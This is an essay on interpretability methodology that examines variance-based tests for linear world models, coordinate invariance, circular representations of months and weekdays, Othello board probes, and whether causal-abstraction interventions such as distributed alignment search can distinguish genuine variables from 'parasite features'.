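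Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reports a similar result for GPT-2's middle layers, where keeping only eight directions, with about 95 per cent of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. But Salfati's explanation doesn't work. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, and finds that sensitivity is roughly equal in all directions while variance is concentrated in a few. Importance would then be concentrated in the same few directions, not spread broadly as Salfati concludes.

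GPT-2 is also unusual. In the final layers of a Pythia model and a Qwen model, variance is spread widely, and Quemy found that the directions with the most variance are roughly the ones that most affect the output. Low variance is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a concept, and the strength of that evidence depends on the network and the layer.

Kutluozen and colleagues accept that their first two tests give too little weight to concepts on low-variance directions, and that a low score rules out only a linear world model of the chosen concepts. Other methods rely more heavily on variance. *ICON decomposition* (2026) ranks concepts by their share of the variance in a network's activations, then checks the ranking against a true importance that is also defined as a share of variance. This check can show that the method estimates the shares correctly, but not that the shares indicate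 what the network relies on.

### Which tests survive a change of coordinates?

Comparing the variance of two coordinates assumes that they share a unit. Lee and Kondor's symmetry argument gives a way to check this assumption, because a fact about the network should still hold after any affine reparameterisation that later weights can compensate for. Neither they nor Kutluozen and colleagues apply that standard to these tests, so the analysis that follows is not in either paper.

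The table shows the sentiment example again, with the second coordinate, text length, divided by 10 and by 100. The next layer's weights can undo either division.

| Text-length coordinate | Its variance | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Divided by 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Divided by 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

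Only forward R² stays fixed. Dividing by the ceiling doesn't help, because the ceiling depends on the same variances.

For a single concept, a change of coordinates can bring reverse R² arbitrarily close to any value between 0 and forward R². Stretching a coordinate that is uncorrelated with the concept lowers the score towards 0. We can raise the score by making the best readout's prediction one of the coordinates and shrinking all the others, until almost all the variance lies in that prediction. The score can't rise above forward R², because no weighted sum of the activations correlates more strongly with the concept than that prediction does.

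The same change works on the random network in the simulation. We can use the readout's two predictions as coordinates and divide the other 1,022 coordinates by a thousand. Since forward R² is 1.000, reverse R² rises from about 0.2 to nearly 1. The network has learned nothing, but it now meets the definition of a linear world model with a tiny residual. Whether a network has an approximate linear world model therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. An exact linear world model, with σ² = 0, remains exact when the coordinates change, because an affine map takes flat sets to flat sets. Whether the activations curve at all is meaningful for the same reason, but the fraction of their variance due to curvature is not.

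Kutluozen and colleagues checked one change of coordinates. When they rescaled each of DINOv3's coordinates to variance 1, reverse R² on SVG-World fell only from 0.181 to 0.175. This rules out a few oversized coordinates as the explanation, but rescaling doesn't change the correlations between coordinates.

Whitening gives the activations variance 1 in every direction, which makes reverse R² independent of the original coordinates. It also makes the score redundant, because for k uncorrelated concepts and d coordinates, reverse R² after whitening equals k/d times the average forward R². On SVG-World k is 12 and d is 768, so no network can score above 0.016. Kutluozen and colleagues measured 0.009 for the pretrained DINOv3 and 0.006 for the random one. The formula gives 0.014 and 0.010, and estimating the whitening and the regressions from 5,000 images would account for most of the difference.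 Spectral concentration also includes whitening, but it first selects the directions of greatest variance, which depend on the coordinates.

The result of the transfer test does not change if the same affine transformation is applied to the activations in both conditions and the readout is fitted by unpenalised least squares. Subtracting each style's average activation, as Kutluozen and colleagues do, does not change it either. But they also penalised large weights, and their results depended on the size of the penalty. The random DINOv3 had a forward R² of 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with one chosen by cross-validation. The difference arises mainly because the random network's activations have 14 to 29 times less variance, so the readout needs larger weights.

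The readout also doesn't fully measure position when it is transferred between styles. Correlation ignores the readout's unit and zero point, but R² doesn't, and Kutluozen and colleagues found an R² of −58.8 for the transferred predictions. After they rescaled the predictions using half of the pictures in the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. In Stevens's terms, a gap of 1 in the readout stands for different distances in the two styles, so one can compare gaps only within a style.

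The comparison can also depend on how concepts are coded as numbers. Any affine recoding of a concept leaves forward and reverse R² unchanged because the fitted weights absorb it, but other recodings can change which network scores higher. On 3D Shapes, the pretrained DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.56 below the random network's when the coding represented hue, for example, as a position on a circle, but 0.08 above it when every concept was coded as an index. Comparing the networks' R² is therefore meaningful for interval concepts, but not for concepts with only an order.

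In some layers, activations are normalised by their overall size, so later weights can compensate for rotations but not for stretching. Shares of variance aren't arbitrary there, because they stay the same under every change the weights can compensate for. But a linear head, such as the one at the end of an image classifier, can compensate for any invertible linear map, including those that change the shares. Kutluozen and colleagues take their activations just before such heads or other projections.

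Quemy's work suggests a replacement for variance that would also work there. It measures the size of a change δ in the activations by δᵀGδ, which approximates the change's effect on the model's output probabilities. If a coordinate is stretched and the head is adjusted to compensate, G changes too, and δᵀGδ stays the same. Quemy uses this measure to compress activations, but it could also replace the squared distances in the formula for reverse R². In the sentiment example, suppose the next layer's two outputs are 5 times the first coordinate and 0.1 times the second, and we measure a change in the activations by the sum of the squared changes in these outputs. Sentiment then accounts for 25 of the 26.25 units of variance in the outputs, which gives a score of 0.95 in every row of the table.

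## What if the concept is not a quantity on a line?

The result of comparing the pretrained DINOv3 with its random copy reversed when Kutluozen and colleagues coded concepts such as hue as index numbers instead of positions on a circle. Hue has no lowest or highest value, since red leads through yellow, green and blue back to red. Months also form a cycle, and some concepts, such as the country a text is about, have no order at all. Defenders of linear and nonlinear readouts disagree most concretely about such concepts. Even if the activations arrange the months perfectly, a single weighted sum may be unable to preserve the relationships between them.

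### Scales into circles, trees and lists

The definition of a scale still works if things are assigned points on a circle, positions on a tree or names in a list instead of numbers. The admissible transformations are then the rearrangements that keep every relation the scale has to preserve. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) comes close to this idea but doesn't connect it with measurement theory. It defines a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between each pair. For dates, the distance is the number of days by the shorter way round the year, so 31 December and 1 January are one day apart.

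Suppose we space the months evenly round a circle and keep the distances between them fixed. We can put January anywhere, but February must then go 30 degrees to one side or the other, and those two positions determine the rest. Any two such scales differ by a rotation or a reflection. If the months must also run in a set direction, the scales can differ only by a rotation. Unlike an interval scale, this scale has no free unit, because a full turn is always one year.

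| What the scale preserves | Admissible transformations | Example | A meaningful claim | A meaningless claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances round a cycle | rotations and reflections | months | December is as close to January as June is to July. | December is further along than January. |
| Distances on a tree | rearrangements that keep every distance | species | Robins are closer to eagles than to trout. | Robins come before eagles. |
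| Only "same" and "different" | any one-to-one renaming | countries | These two texts are about the same country. | One country is midway between two others. |

The last row is Stevens's nominal scale. The first row shows why an average of month numbers is meaningless. December and January are months 12 and 1, and their average, 6.5, falls between June and July. If we number the months from July instead, they become 6 and 7, and the average is still 6.5 but now falls between December and January.

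### Twelve months and one number

No assignment of a single number to each month can keep all calendar neighbours next to each other, because the month with the lowest number has two neighbours in the calendar but only one in the ranking. If the steps between calendar neighbours are all the same size, some must go up and others down, since the twelve steps from January back to January add up to zero. The months just before and after each change of direction then get the same number. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, states a similar theorem for continuous cycles such as hue.

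Suppose a network places the months evenly on a circle of radius 1, starting with January at (1, 0), and the activations have no other coordinates. The best affine readout of the month's number is then 6.5 − h₁ − 3.73h₂.

| Month | Number | Activation | Affine reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | (1, 0) | 5.5 |
| April | 4 | (0, 1) | 2.8 |
| July | 7 | (−1, 0) | 7.5 |
| October | 10 | (0, −1) | 10.2 |
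| December | 12 | (0.87, −0.50) | 7.5 |

The linear readout of month number has an R² of 0.63. It gives July and December the same value and ranks January above April. If we start the year in April, R² stays the same, but the largest errors move from December and January to March and April.

We can solve the problem by using two weighted sums of the activations as the coordinates of a point and reading the month from the point's angle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) train a "circular probe" that does this, with cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12) as the targets for month m. In the table, December's activation is at 330 degrees, eleven steps of 30 degrees from January. Starting the year in April only rotates the targets, and a rotated pair of weighted sums fits them equally well.

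Computing the angle is nonlinear but involves no fitted weights. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in that a small linear subspace contains them, and nonlinear in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Much of the disagreement about months is therefore over what a readout may return, and affine functions are enough if it may return a point in a plane.

A good fit is less informative on real activations, which have thousands of coordinates. If the averages for the twelve months are in general position, two affine readouts can place them around a circle in any order, even alphabetical, so a good fit wouldn't show how the network arranges them. Singh's weak correlation of 0.41 between month order and one leading direction is compatible with a circle, where the best direction reaches a correlation of only about 0.8.

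### Circles in language models

Engels and colleagues first found their circles without labels. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. They grouped similar directions, then plotted the part of each activation that a group accounts for. In GPT-2, separate groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

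Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, give another check, which doesn't use a fitted probe. In the models they studied, the shortest of the 360 possible round trips through the average activations for the seven days always followed the calendar. This is better evidence of cyclic order than a good circular fit, because the circular probe reads from five directions and seven averages differ along at most six, so the probe could fit many other arrangements of the days nearly as well.

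To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125 correctly. The researchers then edited the activation at the word "Monday", moving it to another day's ideal position on the circle and setting its components outside the circle's plane to their averages. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. When they also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

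GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get. It may have the circles anyway because they come from patterns in text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. Renaming every month as the next one, which is one of the cycle's admissible transformations, therefore leaves these frequencies unchanged. The paper also proves that this symmetry shapes the geometry of word vectors.

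In a 12-by-12 table of frequencies for pairs of months, the symmetry means that each frequency depends only on the interval between the two months. The table's basic patterns are then waves round the year, each made of a cosine and a sine of equal strength. If the frequencies also fall smoothly as the interval grows, the slowest wave is the strongest pattern apart from a constant, and its cosine and sine are the two coordinates of a circle. A network that learns these frequencies can therefore acquire a circle of months before it can use that circle.

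### A ring or seven points?

A circle also has points between Monday and Tuesday. If the network represents the week as a continuous ring, rotating the scale through any angle gives an equally good one. If it represents the week as a cycle of seven separate days, only the 14 rotations and reflections that map days onto days give an equally good scale. If it represents the days as seven unrelated categories, all 5,040 ways of permuting their labels are equally good.

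*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fits a smooth curve through seven average activations in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, one for each day of the week. Moving an activation along the curve changed the model's answer smoothly from each day to the next, while moving it in a straight line tended to make the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours. The paper also compares distances between activations with distances between the model's output probabilities. For days of the week, the correlation was 0.99 when the distance between activations was measured along the curve and 0.89 when it was measured in a straight line. For people's ages, which lie on an open curve, the correlation was 0.999 along the curve and 0.36 in a straight line. The model also tends to assign its leftover probability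 to the days next to its answer, which wouldn't be explained by treating the days as seven unrelated categories.

These results favour a cyclic order, but not necessarily a continuous ring. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations along a similar curve at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. They suggest the changes looked smooth at layer 28 because an edit so close to the output affects the answer fairly directly.

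Gupta and colleagues also looked for what the points between days might represent. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this kind of shift, but clock times moved the angle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for a train by at most about a minute. An equally large move in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence could refer to either of two days, its activation moved from one of them towards the ring's centre, not to a point halfway round the ring between them.

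So we can say that the model represents Tuesday as next to Monday, but not that it represents Monday evening as a point between the two. The steps alone would be weaker evidence, because part of the pattern comes from the separate tokens for the names of the days. Colours and temperatures vary continuously and may be different. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that the output changes smoothly along curves for both, but ruling out the same explanation would require edits at an early layer.

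### Calculating with months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating halfway round a circle of months. When they copied the relevant part of an activation at layer 18 from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 or 114. Across such tests, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and it never answered with a month.

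The copied activations also distinguished a sum of 9 from a sum of 21. Both correspond to September and would be the same point on a cycle of months, so the model must represent the sum as a count at this stage. The model uses circles in the addition, but they repeat at intervals such as 2, 5 or 10 units, not 12. Reading each circle takes two affine readouts, one for its cosine and one for its sine. Several circles together can identify a number, as the hands of a clock give the time.

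The circular arrangement of the answer becomes reliably readable only around layers 22 to 25. August therefore has a position on a circle at one place in the network and contributes the number 8 at another. A claim about the scale on which a model represents months must specify a layer and a token.

### Why a quantity might lie on a curve

Even a concept with an ordinary numerical scale may not lie on a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line. An affine readout of the activations after the first layer predicts this count with an R² of 0.985. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six directions to capture 95 per cent of their variance.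 Replacing the activation's component in those six directions with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

Modell and colleagues suggest that such curves exist because they let the next layer compute more functions with weighted sums. If an activation is the count t, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with t. If the activation is (h₁, h₂) = (t, t²), the affine function 80h₁ − h₂ − 1600 equals −(t − 40)², which is highest when t is 40. A hidden unit could use this to detect counts close to 40. Curvature therefore lets affine readouts compute nonlinear functions of a concept. This supports using affine readouts, but not assuming that one direction holds everything about the count.

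Claims about the order of points along a curve are separate from claims about the distances between them, much as ordinal claims are separate from interval claims on a line. In GPT-2, Modell and colleagues found that the positions of the years 1900 to 1999 along a curve had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with the calendar. Distances along the curve didn't match differences in years, because recent years were further apart. Once they replaced each year by log(2019 − year), the distances had a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

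The formula's constant, 2019, is the year GPT-2 was released, which makes the formula plausible. But the formula was introduced after ordinary years had failed, so it needs an independent test. If the explanation is right, the best constant should be a later year for models released later.

### Othello and the choice of concept

In the Othello case, linear probes did poorly because of the concept they were trained to read. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves. They did not give it the rules or any description of the board, but its top-ranked next move was legal 99.99 per cent of the time. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer were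 wrong on as few as 1.7 per cent. Li and colleagues inferred that any representation of the board had no simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but changed the labels. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
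| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The linear probe scored 75 per cent, but it seems to have learned almost nothing about colour. In the games that Li and colleagues used, about 53 per cent of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would score about 76 per cent.

An admissible recoding of a nominal scale can rename the labels, but each new label must depend only on the old one. Changing "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" meets this condition within a single position but not across moves, because the new label also depends on whose turn it is. When black is to move, black stones are "mine" and white stones are "yours", and after the move the labels swap.

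The rule for meaningful claims also shows that colour and ownership are different attributes. A one-to-one renaming can't change whether two labels are the same. Yet for a stone that wasn't flipped on the last move, the claim that its square has the same label as one move earlier is true of colour and false of ownership. The probe scores confirm that the two attributes differ. Renaming the classes only reorders the sets of weights in a linear probe, so it can't change the probe's best possible accuracy and can't explain the rise from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent.

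Ownership is also more directly useful for predicting legal moves. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's stones between the player's own, so the rule is the same for both players when stated in terms of ownership. Nanda and colleagues changed a stone's owner by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. The network then made 0.10 errors on average in predicting the legal moves on the edited board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' more elaborate method, based on their nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12 errors.

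The earlier result about colour still holds, because colour is an exclusive-or of ownership and turn. A nonlinear probe can combine the two itself, so its high accuracy did not show that a simpler attribute was available. The failure of a linear readout is therefore a reason to ask whether the concept is the right one before enlarging the class of readouts.

Nanda and colleagues discuss a different example, a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Physicists need the squared distance to calculate gravity, so one could call the neuron a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. In this case, squaring only recodes the distance, because it needs no other information and preserves order. It does change ratios. Distances of 2 and 4 become 4 and 16, so the larger value is four times the smaller instead of twice.

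Without some restriction, we could rescue any linear claim by changing the concept. For any weights w, we can define a concept as "w·h is positive", and a linear readout will then find it perfectly. Ownership avoids this problem because anyone can work it out from the record of a game without looking at the activations, one definition covers all 64 squares, and editing the network's representation of it changes the network's moves as the rules predict. A concept proposed to replace another failed one should meet similar conditions, preferably on data that wasn't used to choose it.

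## Can interventions replace a limit on the readout class?

Nanda and colleagues probed the Othello network for who owns each stone, then edited ownership in the activations, and the network's predicted moves changed to match. The edit tests whether the rest of the network uses what the probe reads. A probe score can't test this, because it only compares activations with labels. This suggests that we could accept any readout, whether linear, quadratic or learned, if changing what it reads changes the network's behaviour as a change in the concept should.

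There is a good case for using interventions instead of limiting the readout class. Critics distrust large probes because a large probe may compute the concept rather than read it from the network. After an edit to the activations, the network's own later layers produce the answer, and nobody has trained those layers to suit the readout. A concept stored as an exclusive-or would pass this test if later layers use it, although no affine readout can find it. The test would also reject an accurate affine readout that picked up information the network carries but does not use. Edits also come closer than labels to meeting the requirements of measurement theory, since editing someone's birth year in the activations should change the network's answer about that person's age.

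### Swapping a carry

Causal abstraction makes the proposal precise. It counts a network as implementing an algorithm if the two respond in the same way to corresponding interventions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two-digit addition. The algorithm adds the units digits, records whether there is a carry, and adds the carry to the sum of the tens digits. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 = 91 and 0 for 18 + 11 = 29.

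If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but replace its carry with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, the units digit is still 1 and the tens digit is 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, so the answer becomes 81. If a network has a carry variable, making the same replacement inside the network should also produce 81. This test is demanding because neither sum normally gives 81.

To make the replacement, the researcher must know where the network stores the carry. Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger and colleagues, learns this from examples. It uses an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to turn the activation h into an equally long list of new coordinates. The researcher reserves one or more of these coordinates for the carry and repeats the following steps for many pairs of sums.

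1. Run the network on 27 + 64 (the base) and on 18 + 11 (the source), and record both activations at a chosen layer and token.
2. Apply φ to both activations.
3. Copy the reserved coordinates from the source to the base, and leave the base's other coordinates alone.
4. Apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation, put it into the network's run on the base, and let the later layers finish.
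5. Adjust φ to make the algorithm's answer, 81, more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The researcher then tries new pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

The reserved coordinates are readouts, so a limit on φ is also a limit on the readout class. If φ is a rotation, as in the original method, the network's carry has to be a weighted sum of its activations. But φ also does something that an ordinary readout doesn't, because its inverse determines how to write a new value back. For a linear map with one reserved coordinate, the whole swap comes down to

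h_new = h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base) v.

Here w is the vector of weights that reads the carry, and v is the direction in which the swap writes it, with w·v = 1. If the map is a rotation, v must equal w, but other linear maps allow v to point in a different direction. An accurate affine readout therefore gives us w but does not determine v.

A causal abstraction has the same form as a measurement scale, although researchers who work on these abstractions don't usually compare the two. The abstraction maps activations to an algorithm's variables in a way that preserves the effects of interventions. The next question in measurement theory would be how many other maps preserve those effects equally well.

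### Every algorithm fits

The answer is discouraging. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. There are only countably many possible inputs, as with texts or digital images.
2. No two inputs share an activation at any layer.
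3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give that answer outright, without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and coordinates to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are easy to accept for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail for a model with a very large vocabulary, but seems to hold in practice.

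The proof constructs φ by giving every sum its own code number and putting that code in every new coordinate. With two coordinates, 27 + 64 might become (5, 5) and 18 + 11 might become (8, 8). The coordinate reserved for the carry then identifies the whole sum, and so determines the carry. Swapping in that coordinate from 18 + 11 changes (5, 5) to (8, 5). No real sum has mismatched codes, so we can let φ⁻¹ map (8, 5) to an unused activation that makes the network answer 81. There are only countably many mismatches, and uncountably many activations produce each answer, so each mismatch can have its own activation and φ stays invertible.

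In effect, φ is now a lookup table of the right answer for every swap. The same method works for a rival algorithm that stores the whole first number and then adds the second. Replacing 27 with 18 should now give 18 + 64 = 82, so we map (8, 5) to an activation that makes the network answer 82. Both algorithms then score 100 per cent at the same layer of the same network. The later layers produce the answer, as the case for interventions requires, but φ⁻¹ supplies them with an activation selected for that answer. A powerful alignment map can therefore compute the answer before writing the activation back, just as a powerful probe can compute a concept after reading the activation.

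A similar problem in philosophy is called Newman's objection. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can learn from science only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, and not what the parts or relations are. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that one can define relations with any given pattern on any collection that has enough things in it. So if we know only that such relations exist, we know almost nothing except how many things there are. Sutter and colleagues don't mention Newman, but their proof also relies on counting. It works because there are more activations than swaps. In both cases, the claim is informative only if we specify which relations or maps are allowed.

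### What trained maps achieve

An alignment map may exist but be impossible to learn, so experiments are needed to test whether it can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues first used a three-layer network that receives four short vectors. Its task is to determine whether the first two vectors are equal and the last two are equal, or neither pair is. The obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two answers. With rotations as alignment maps, interchange accuracy for this algorithm dropped at the third layer, which would suggest that the two answers are no longer separate there. With invertible neural networks as maps, accuracy was almost perfect at every layer.

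The most complex maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights, where guessing would get about 50. These networks can't do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption.

The language-model experiments used four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The algorithm stores in a variable whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other person. If we swap in the variable's value from a sentence in which the giver was named first, the model should answer "Kristi". Invertible neural networks achieved 100 per cent interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size. With less accuracy, they also fitted the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

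Simpler maps were more informative. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers fitted the model almost perfectly throughout training, but maps with one or two layers succeeded only later, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. Training therefore seems to make the variable easier to reach, even though a strong enough map could reach something that passes for it from the start. As with measures of probe complexity, someone still has to decide how much complexity to allow.

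Sutter and colleagues also ran an experiment with a known right answer. The task was to evaluate "(A and B) or (B and C)", where each letter stands for the claim that two vectors are equal. One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C" separately. Another computes B and "A or C", which gives the same final answer by the distributive law. The researchers trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in particular second-layer neurons, and another to store the second algorithm's variables there. The table gives approximate interchange accuracy at that layer.

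| The network uses | Algorithm tested | Neurons or rotations (%) | Invertible neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | the same | 100 | 100 |
| "A and B", "B and C" | B, "A or C" | 75 | nearly 100 |
| B, "A or C" | the same | 100 | 100 |
| B, "A or C" | "A and B", "B and C" | 65 | 100 |

The simple maps identified the right algorithm both times, and the powerful ones did not distinguish the two. This is the best evidence in the paper for limiting φ. But the training had placed the variables in separate neurons, which is the arrangement the simple maps are designed to detect. The experiment doesn't show how well they would work on a network that stores its variables in a curved or tangled form.

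No trained map could fit one of the algorithms for the task with four vectors, which stores the whole first vector. Interchange accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. The invertible neural network could memorise 1,000 training swaps with over 99 per cent accuracy, but when trained on 1.28 million it never got above 55 per cent, even on those same swaps. It was apparently too small to hold the table that the proof describes. So although a suitable map exists for any algorithm, researchers cannot currently train one for every algorithm.

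### Names the map has never seen

Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that a lookup table isn't an explanation, and that testing on new inputs should reveal one. Sutter and colleagues largely agree. They describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting, and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the map can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

The main tests on Pythia used new sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in the maps' training data. When training and testing used different names, none of the maps worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the invertible neural network still scored 100 per cent and rotations did reasonably well. The perfect score on the untrained model in the main tests therefore seems to have depended on familiar names.

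This reply gives a reason to believe in a nonlinear variable, whereas a fixed limit to linear maps would rule one out in advance. But a researcher has to decide how the new inputs should differ from the old ones, just as the designer of a control task has to decide what to randomise. New sentences weren't enough here, and another task might need new verbs or sentence structures. Sutter and colleagues also report the test with new names only for the largest model, so we don't know whether the maps for the small trained models, which never learn the task, would have failed it.

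They call the problem a dilemma. The method proves nothing if φ is unrestricted, but restricting φ to linear maps assumes an answer to how networks encode variables. They lean towards rotations because the accuracy of rotations follows the model's own performance, but say they can't justify this preference formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so the rotations may have learned part of the task themselves.

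### A gender neuron that controls verbs

Limiting readouts to linear maps doesn't solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine an English language model in which one direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender as −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. No later layer reads this neuron, so the model's outputs don't change.

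Suppose someone now claims that the model uses gender to choose the verb, with "is" after a man and "are" after a woman. In the table, the first number is the gender neuron's value and the second is the position along the verb direction. The model writes "are" if the second number is positive. The numbers are illustrative.

| Activation | Gender neuron | Verb direction | Next verb |
|---|---|---|---|
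| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −1 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | +1 | −1 | is |
| Man, with the woman's gender written to the neuron only | +1 | −1 | is |
| Man, with the woman's gender written along (1, 1) | +1 | +1 | are |
| Woman, with the man's gender written along (1, 1) | −1 | −3 | is |

All three swaps read gender with w = (1, 0). The first writes it along v = (1, 0) and correctly shows that the neuron has no effect. The other two write along v = (1, 1), which is equally legitimate for a linear map because w·v is still 1, but they make gender appear to control the verb. The woman's value of +1 is 2 higher than the man's, so the swap adds 2 to both coordinates and pushes the activation into the plural region. The alignment map carries information from a neuron the model never uses to a direction that it uses.

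Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. The map connects these directions, although the model doesn't. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a linear map exists if the inputs fall into two groups that are far apart compared with the spread within each group. The swap can then amplify the difference between two inputs enough to change the output if they come from different groups, but not if they come from the same one. In the example, if readings within one gender differed by up to 0.5, swapping between two men would move the activation by at most 0.5 along the verb direction. It would stay at −0.5 or below, so the verb would still be "is".

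Rotations are safer because they can't amplify, but they can still find a parasite. A rotation that reads and writes halfway between the two directions moves the man's activation only to (0, 0), on the boundary between "is" and "are". If the gender neuron returned −2 and +2 instead, the same rotation would move it from (−2, −1) to (0, 1), and the verb would change. Nothing reads the neuron, so its scale makes no difference to the model, but whether the rotation finds a parasite depends on that scale. This follows from the conditions in Sutter and colleagues' theorem for rotations, though they don't draw this conclusion.

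This algorithm should be rejected before any swapping, because a full comparison between network and algorithm includes their behaviour without intervention. The algorithm predicts "are" after "the woman next to the counter", while the unedited model writes "is". The proof for linear maps in fact requires the unedited answers to match, though this isn't among its stated assumptions. But comparing unedited behaviour doesn't help with addition, where the model already gives the right answers.

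### Parasites in real language models

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. After a rotation, the map could also stretch or mix two of the new coordinates. They trained maps to make the subject's gender control the verb in Pythia-1B and tested them on new sentence pairs. The maps worked across many layers and more consistently than rotations.

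They measured success by how much a swap raises the odds of the intended verb form over the original one. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best map of this kind multiplied these odds by about 17, and the best rotation multiplied them by 8. In GPT-2 Medium, the best map reached 12 and the best rotation 13, so allowing only rotations would have made no difference. A map for genuine number agreement between subject and verb in Pythia-1B multiplied the odds by about 74.

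Nobody would believe that gender determines verb number, so this parasite is harmless. The carry is more serious because it is a plausible variable and is included in an established interpretability benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit additions right, but rotations had failed to find a carry in it. The slightly more flexible maps succeeded, and a researcher could easily have reported that the model had a carry after all.

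Three checks suggest otherwise. Sutter and colleagues first changed the target so that swapping the carry should change the answer by a number n other than 10. With n = 7, for example, giving 27 + 64 the carry from 18 + 11 should lower the answer from 91 to 84. No method of addition has a carry worth 7, yet the maps achieved at least 96.6 per cent accuracy for every n from 1 to 9. Success with n = 10 is therefore hardly evidence of a carry. This is a control task for interventions, and it would take little effort to run whenever someone reports a high interchange accuracy.

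Next they removed the two directions that the map uses, and the model's accuracy on additions fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random directions instead left it at 99.12 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 over ten trials. The drop of about 0.3 points is larger than this random variation but very small for a variable that half of all additions would need. As the paper notes, models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this check isn't conclusive.

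The third and most direct check was to move activations to points all over the plane of the map's two special coordinates and record how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed by 10 along the other. Moving an activation from the typical position for a sum without a carry to the typical position for a sum with one would therefore not change the answer. For genuine number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects lay on opposite sides of the line where the verb changes.

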